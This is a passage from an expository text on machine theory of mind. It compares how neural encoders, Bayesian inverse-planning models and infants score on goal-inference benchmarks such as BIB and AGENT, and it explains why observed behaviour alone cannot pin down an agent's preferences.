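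*ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a newer Sally-Anne test for agents that summarise their partners in learned tokens. An observer watches two players in an Overcooked kitchen with eight cupboards, and the second player rearranges the ingredients. The observer then predicts where the first player will look for each ingredient and reports where each one really is. The second answer helps show whether a mistake about the player comes from misjudging the player's belief or from losing track of the ingredients. Agents trained with ToM2Vec performed better than those using the other methods compared.

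## What encoders capture and miss about goals and intentions

Sally will look in the basket only if she wants her marble back, so predicting her next move takes a guess about her goal as well as her belief. Papers on encoders often use "goal" and "intention" for whatever a decoder predicts, but the two words differ from each other and from mere habit:

- A *behavioural regularity* is a pattern in an agent's actions, such as carrying onions to the left pot.
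- A *goal* is an outcome that an agent adjusts its actions to bring about. If the usual way stops working, the agent tries another.
- An *intention* is a plan to which an agent has committed itself. The agent has chosen one way to reach its goal and doesn't reopen the question whenever another way looks slightly better.

According to *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), infants begin to understand after their first birthday that a person may consider several plans for achieving a goal and then choose one.

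Suppose three cooks all carry every onion to the left pot, which is slightly closer than the right one. The habitual cook does this without wanting anything from it. The flexible cook wants soup and chooses the best pot again at every step. The committed cook also wants soup, but decided on the left pot at the start. Their behaviour differs only if something in the kitchen changes.

| Cook | The left pot breaks before the cook sets out | A shortcut to the right pot opens while the cook is walking |
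|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Goes to the left pot anyway | Continues to the left pot |
| Flexible | Goes to the right pot | Turns towards the right pot |
| Committed | Goes to the right pot | Continues to the left pot |

If an encoder's data on these cooks comes only from the unchanged kitchen, their trajectories are identical, so their embeddings are too, whatever the encoder's design. ToMnet's blind agents were similar, because their preferences did not show in their behavior.

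### A benchmark borrowed from infant research

Infants seem to distinguish the goal of a movement from regularities in the movement itself early. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then swapped places. Infants aged five and nine months looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, which suggests they had expected it to follow the ball.

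Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned this and similar experiments into a test for machines. Each episode consists of nine short videos of simple shapes in a gridworld seen from above. In eight *familiarisation trials*, an agent behaves consistently. The ninth video is a test trial with either an expected or an unexpected outcome. The unexpected outcome usually looks more like the familiarisation trials, so an observer that only matches appearances will get it wrong. There are five kinds of task:

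- **Preference.** An agent always goes to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place. When the objects swap places, it should follow the object.
- **Multi-agent.** It is surprising if this agent goes to the other object, but not if a newcomer does.
- **Inaccessible goal.** Going to the other object is not surprising if walls surround the preferred one.
- **Efficiency.** An agent that used to walk around a barrier should go straight once the barrier has gone. An agent that took detours for no reason may keep taking them.
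- **Instrumental action.** An agent uses a key to remove a barrier around an object. It should fetch the key only if the barrier is in the way.

A neural model's surprise is its largest prediction error at any step of the test trial. The model's score is the percentage of paired trials in which its surprise is higher for the unexpected outcome than for the expected one, so random guessing scores 50.

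The models can first train on 28,000 background episodes, which contain only expected outcomes. These episodes cover the skills needed for the test but don't combine them. For example, in the episodes about preferences, both objects are right next to the agent, so it hardly has to navigate.

### How the neural models scored

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet, using the familiarisation trials as the past episodes. Two predict the agent's actions: one averages over separate steps, and the other reads the steps in order with a recurrent network. The third predicts the next frame of the video.

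*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) tests a video transformer. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces IRENE, which receives a graph of the objects and their positions instead of an image. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning without a neural encoder.

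| Task | Actions, averaging | Actions, recurrent | Video, recurrent | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency, old path now too long | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
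| Efficiency, inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental, barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

All the neural models learned that agents take short paths, but most did not learn what a particular agent wants. The averaging network scored far below chance on preference because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place rather than pursue the same goal. The two recurrent networks made little use of the familiarisation trials and predicted in about 70 per cent of trials that the agent would go to the closer object.

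The video transformer did much better on preference, but Hein and Diepold found that some of its other successes came from quirks of the training data. The key is always next to the agent in the background episodes but usually far away in the test, where the transformer still gave the key's position as at least a possible first step in 47 per cent of cases. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish although nobody had used the key. It scored well on two of the three instrumental tasks without having learned what the key does.

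The same transformer did badly with inefficient agents even though it had the information it needed. Its lowest layers responded differently to efficient and inefficient agents, but this difference almost disappeared in the higher layers. An encoder can therefore represent a trait without using it in the final prediction.

IRENE scored at chance on the preference task, and training it on different background episodes hardly changed that score. Bortoletto and colleagues nevertheless conclude from its multi-agent score that it can tie preferences to particular agents. But a version whose graph connected only adjacent items scored 98.2 on the multi-agent task, while staying at chance on preference and falling to 31.7 on the efficiency task with the old path. This suggests a network can do well on the multi-agent task for reasons that have little to do with preferences.

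### How infants compare

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed BIB's videos to 11-month-olds over video calls and measured how long they looked at each outcome. They treated efficient and inefficient agents as separate tasks, making six in all, and 47 to 49 infants completed each task.

The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in only two tasks, preference (p = 0.049) and efficient agents (p = 0.008). An earlier experiment with 24 infants per task found the same two effects, which makes the borderline preference result more credible. Looking times did not differ reliably in the other four tasks, and Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons. In the multi-agent task, the newcomer appeared only in the expected outcome, so infants may have looked longer at it because it was new. The infants had also never handled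 anything like the key, and may not have understood how it worked.

BIB's scoring is based on what earlier experiments found about infants, but the infants tested on BIB did not show everything those experiments found. The Bayesian model scored 99.2 on the multi-agent task, but its responses match the benchmark's answers more closely than they match the infants' responses.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern. The distance was between 0.30 and 0.49 for the three original networks, but only 0.14 for a hypothetical observer that is never surprised. This comparison is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the infants' average preferences for one outcome were small, and an observer with no preferences will always be close to such a group. The preference task gives clearer evidence, because the infants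 expected the agent to follow the object, while the networks either predicted that it would return to the old place or favored neither outcome.

### What built-in assumptions buy

The Bayesian model assumes that each agent has a probability θ of choosing each object as its goal, and an efficiency β. Once the agent has a goal, its action probabilities are proportional to exp(−β × cost), the usual rule in inverse planning. The cost is 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal step. The model infers θ and β from the familiarisation trials, and its surprise is high if the test trial changes these estimates a lot.

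For example, suppose the model starts by counting one imaginary trip to a blue object and one to a red object, so that each is equally likely to be the agent's goal. After eight real trips to the blue object, the probability that the agent will choose blue again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9. If the agent then goes to the red object, the probability that red is its goal rises from 0.1 to almost 1, which is a large surprise. For a new agent, that probability rises only from 0.5, so the surprise is smaller. If walls surround the blue object, the model removes blue from the options before the agent moves, so going to the red object is no surprise. The same calculation thus handles three of BIB's five tasks.

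These assumptions let the model learn an agent's preference from eight trials, with almost no training. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to specify the rules of the gridworld, including how keys work, and the kinds of goal an agent can have. Because every goal in the model is an object to reach, it couldn't infer that an agent wants to patrol a corridor or stay away from another agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the rules and goals gets harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

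Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with this model because, they say, it makes strong assumptions and measures surprise using classifiers tuned with synthetic data similar to the test. Such classifiers need examples of implausible behaviour, which BIB's background episodes don't include. This is a fair objection to comparing the scores directly. But access to clean data about objects can't explain the whole gap, because IRENE has it too.

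Neither approach shows much about intentions in the sense of committed plans. The Bayesian agent keeps one goal throughout a trial, but its next action, like the flexible cook's, depends only on that goal and the current state. BIB's instrumental tasks test whether an observer understands that fetching a key serves a further goal. None of these tasks makes a different plan slightly better halfway through, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an observer can recognise commitment.

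### Familiar and unfamiliar situations in AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison using 3D animations in which agents climb ramps, jump over walls and cross gaps to reach objects. Its four scenarios cover preferences, efficient action, hidden obstacles, and how much effort an agent will put into reaching an object. Each scenario includes several types of trial, designed to catch particular shortcuts.

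One of their models, ToMnet-G, extends ToMnet with a graph network. The other, BIPaCK, combines inverse planning with a physics simulator. It proposes rewards and costs for the agent, simulates the path the agent would take under them, and measures how much the agent's actual path differs from the simulated one.

When training covered every type of trial, ToMnet-G ranked the surprising video above the expected one in 90 per cent of pairs, compared with 96 per cent for BIPaCK and 91 per cent for a single human rater. ToMnet-G's score fell to 65 per cent on a type of trial missing from training, and to 71 per cent when a whole scenario was missing. BIPaCK scored 94 per cent in both cases.

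In two types of preference trial, a difficult obstacle always stood in front of the less preferred object. ToMnet-G got all of these trials right, but only 57 and 67 per cent of those in the two types where the obstacles were equal. Shu and colleagues conclude that it was predicting that agents avoid difficult obstacles, without using the agents' preferences. In another test, the surprising video in each pair showed an agent passing through a solid wall. When trained without trials of that type, ToMnet-G ranked only 5 per cent of the pairs correctly.

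BIPaCK can also fail when its assumptions are wrong. Its largest drop came in trials with a low wall, where it used a wrong estimate of the effort of jumping and predicted that the agent would walk around. It also needs an accurate reconstruction of the 3D scene and a model of its physics, which may not be available outside a simulation. According to Bortoletto and colleagues, no other paper had tested a model on AGENT by 2024, probably because neither the benchmark code nor the model code was public.

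### One choice with three explanations

Inverse planning does well on both benchmarks because its assumptions hold for the animated agents, which take efficient paths to objects. Without such assumptions, even unlimited observation may not be enough to determine an agent's goal.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and goes left with probability

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

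Here d is how much more the agent values left than right, and b is its rationality. b works like the Bayesian model's β, except that it can be negative, in which case the agent tends to take the option it values less. An observer who finds that the agent goes left 88 per cent of the time can infer that b × d is about 2, but can't determine b or d separately.

| Agent | b | d | P(left) | P(left) if going left costs 0.5 |
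|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, slightly prefers left | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Careless, strongly prefers left | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mixed up, prefers right | −2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The mixed-up agent could be a player who hasn't noticed that the left and right buttons are swapped. If the penalty for going left increases, this player tries even harder to go right and so goes left more often.

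An encoder trained only on choices made without the cost can't improve its predictions by separating these three agents, because they all produce the same kind of trajectory and the best prediction for each is 0.88. These trajectories also contain no information that distinguishes the agents, so a larger network or more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

The penalty lowers the log-odds of going left by 0.5 × b, to b × (d − 0.5). For the careful agent they fall from 2 to 1, so b = 2 and therefore d = 1.

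But this calculation works only if the observer knows what the cost is worth to the agent. Suppose the mixed-up agent enjoys what the observer takes to be a cost, and gains 0.5 from it. Its log-odds are then −2 × (−1 + 0.5) = 1, and it goes left 73 per cent of the time, just as often as the careful agent. The careless agent also matches if the cost is worth 1 to it instead of 0.5. The careless agent's match is harmless, because doubling every value and halving b only changes the units, but the mixed-up agent wants the opposite of what the careful agent wants.

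### The general argument

An agent's behaviour can leave its rewards ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace this point to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. If every outcome is worth zero, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is compatible with a perfectly rational agent that wants nothing. Amin and Singh later showed that watching a rational agent in enough different environments removes all the ambiguity except the choice of units. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails if the agent's rationality is also unknown.

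1. At best, an observer can learn an agent's entire policy π, including what it would do in every state.
2. That policy comes from a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, so π = p(R). The observer sees neither p nor R.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces π. One such planner ignores the rewards and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
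4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right one.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about rewards or planners that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

The third step may look like a trick, because nobody would take a planner that ignores rewards seriously. People usually dismiss such explanations by preferring simpler ones, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. Several absurd explanations come close to that minimum. In one, the agent wants nothing and simply follows π. In another, it gets a reward of 1 for taking the action π prescribes, and greedily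 maximizes that reward.

A sensible account of a person's preferences is probably long, because it also has to include many details about that person's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this last claim as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. Their result about reversed preferences is harder to avoid. If a planner p and rewards R explain the behaviour, then so do the opposite planner and the opposite rewards, as with the mixed-up agent. Describing the reversed pair takes hardly any extra code, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two pairs.

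### What more evidence can settle

Observing an agent in varied environments rules out many explanations of its behavior. BIB's preference task does this by swapping the objects, and a broken pot does it for the habitual cook. An encoder benefits only if its training includes the same kind of variation. Suppose it sees the three agents' choices only without the cost and must predict their choices with it. If the agents are equally common, its best prediction is the average of 0.73, 0.82 and 0.95, which is 0.83. If it also sees choices with the cost, it can learn to represent b and d separately. That should help with new agents and with costs in a similar range, but as ToMnet-G's failures show, it may not help with a kind of obstacle missing from training.

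Small differences between environments also provide little evidence. With a cost of 0.5, it takes about 130 choices on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that an agent is careful rather than careless. An observer that can intervene needs fewer choices, because it can set the cost to the most informative value. With a cost of 2, the careful agent goes left 12 per cent of the time and the careless one 50 per cent, so about nine choices are enough. In the cooking game, a player could test whether its partner is committed to a pot by opening a shortcut to the other pot.

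Such interventions help by showing what the agent does in new situations. But they only show behaviour, so they can't rule out an agent that has every preference reversed and a planner that works against those preferences, because it would behave the same way. A developer who can inspect or edit an artificial agent's internal workings has a kind of evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't cover.

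### What assumptions and labels add

Assuming that agents are roughly rational rules out the mixed-up agent. The Bayesian model for BIB does this by allowing only positive values of β, and it fixes the units by setting the cost of a step to 1. Such an assumption carries over to unobserved situations, as BIPaCK's results on unfamiliar trials show. If the assumption is false, its errors carry over too. An observer that assumes b = 1 will conclude that the careful agent has d = 2, and will predict 0.82 instead of 0.73 once there is a cost. People's mistakes are often systematic, and more observation under the wrong assumption only makes the observer more confident.

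People make such assumptions about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and that behaviour alone couldn't explain this agreement. They infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation. The infants' expectation that agents move efficiently could be one of these, although 11-month-olds have had time to learn it.

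An encoder also relies on assumptions, which come from its training population. If that population contains equal numbers of careful and careless agents and no mixed-up ones, the encoder's best prediction for the choice with a penalty is 0.77. It will predict about the same for a mixed-up agent, no matter how many of that agent's choices it observes without the penalty. This prediction is reasonable for agents from the training population but may be far off for agents from outside it.

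Another option is to train the encoder with labels of each agent's true goal or plan, as some systems in earlier sections do. Labels force an embedding to separate goals whenever the behaviour differs, even if the difference hardly affects the next action, but they can't separate agents whose observed behaviour is the same. For example, if a group of training agents all go left 88 per cent of the time and 70 per cent of the group are careful, the encoder can only learn to assign "careful" a probability of 0.7 for such agents. That probability is specific to the training population and may be wrong for any other.

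Labels for people are also less reliable than labels from a simulator. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A partner who says "I'll take the left pot" during the game still gives new evidence about an intention, if the partner is honest and sticks to it.

### Whether prediction is enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires roughly means behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires. On this view, if two accounts of an agent make the same predictions in every possible situation, no fact makes one right and the other wrong. The careful agent and its exact reverse would then be two descriptions of one agent, and an encoder would miss nothing by failing to distinguish them.

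Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), editors of the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, treat as open the related question of whether AI models of minds should reflect biological processes or whether "purely instrumental performance suffices".

Dennett's view sets a higher standard than most encoders meet, because it concerns every situation the agent might face. The careful, careless and mixed-up agents behave differently once going left is penalized, so an observer that treats them alike will mispredict at least some of them. Low loss on familiar agents in familiar mazes is much weaker evidence that an encoder meets this standard than accurate prediction in new situations would be. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about tests that a language model can pass without considering anyone's mental states.

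An ego agent also needs more than prediction when it acts on another agent's behalf. Suppose it has to choose left or right for the other agent. If that agent is careful, the ego agent should choose left. If that agent's preferences are reversed and it keeps acting against them, the ego agent should choose right. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so an opponent that only wants to anticipate the next move can use either. A partner that wants to help has to decide which account is true, and it can't do so by observing more of the agent's choices.
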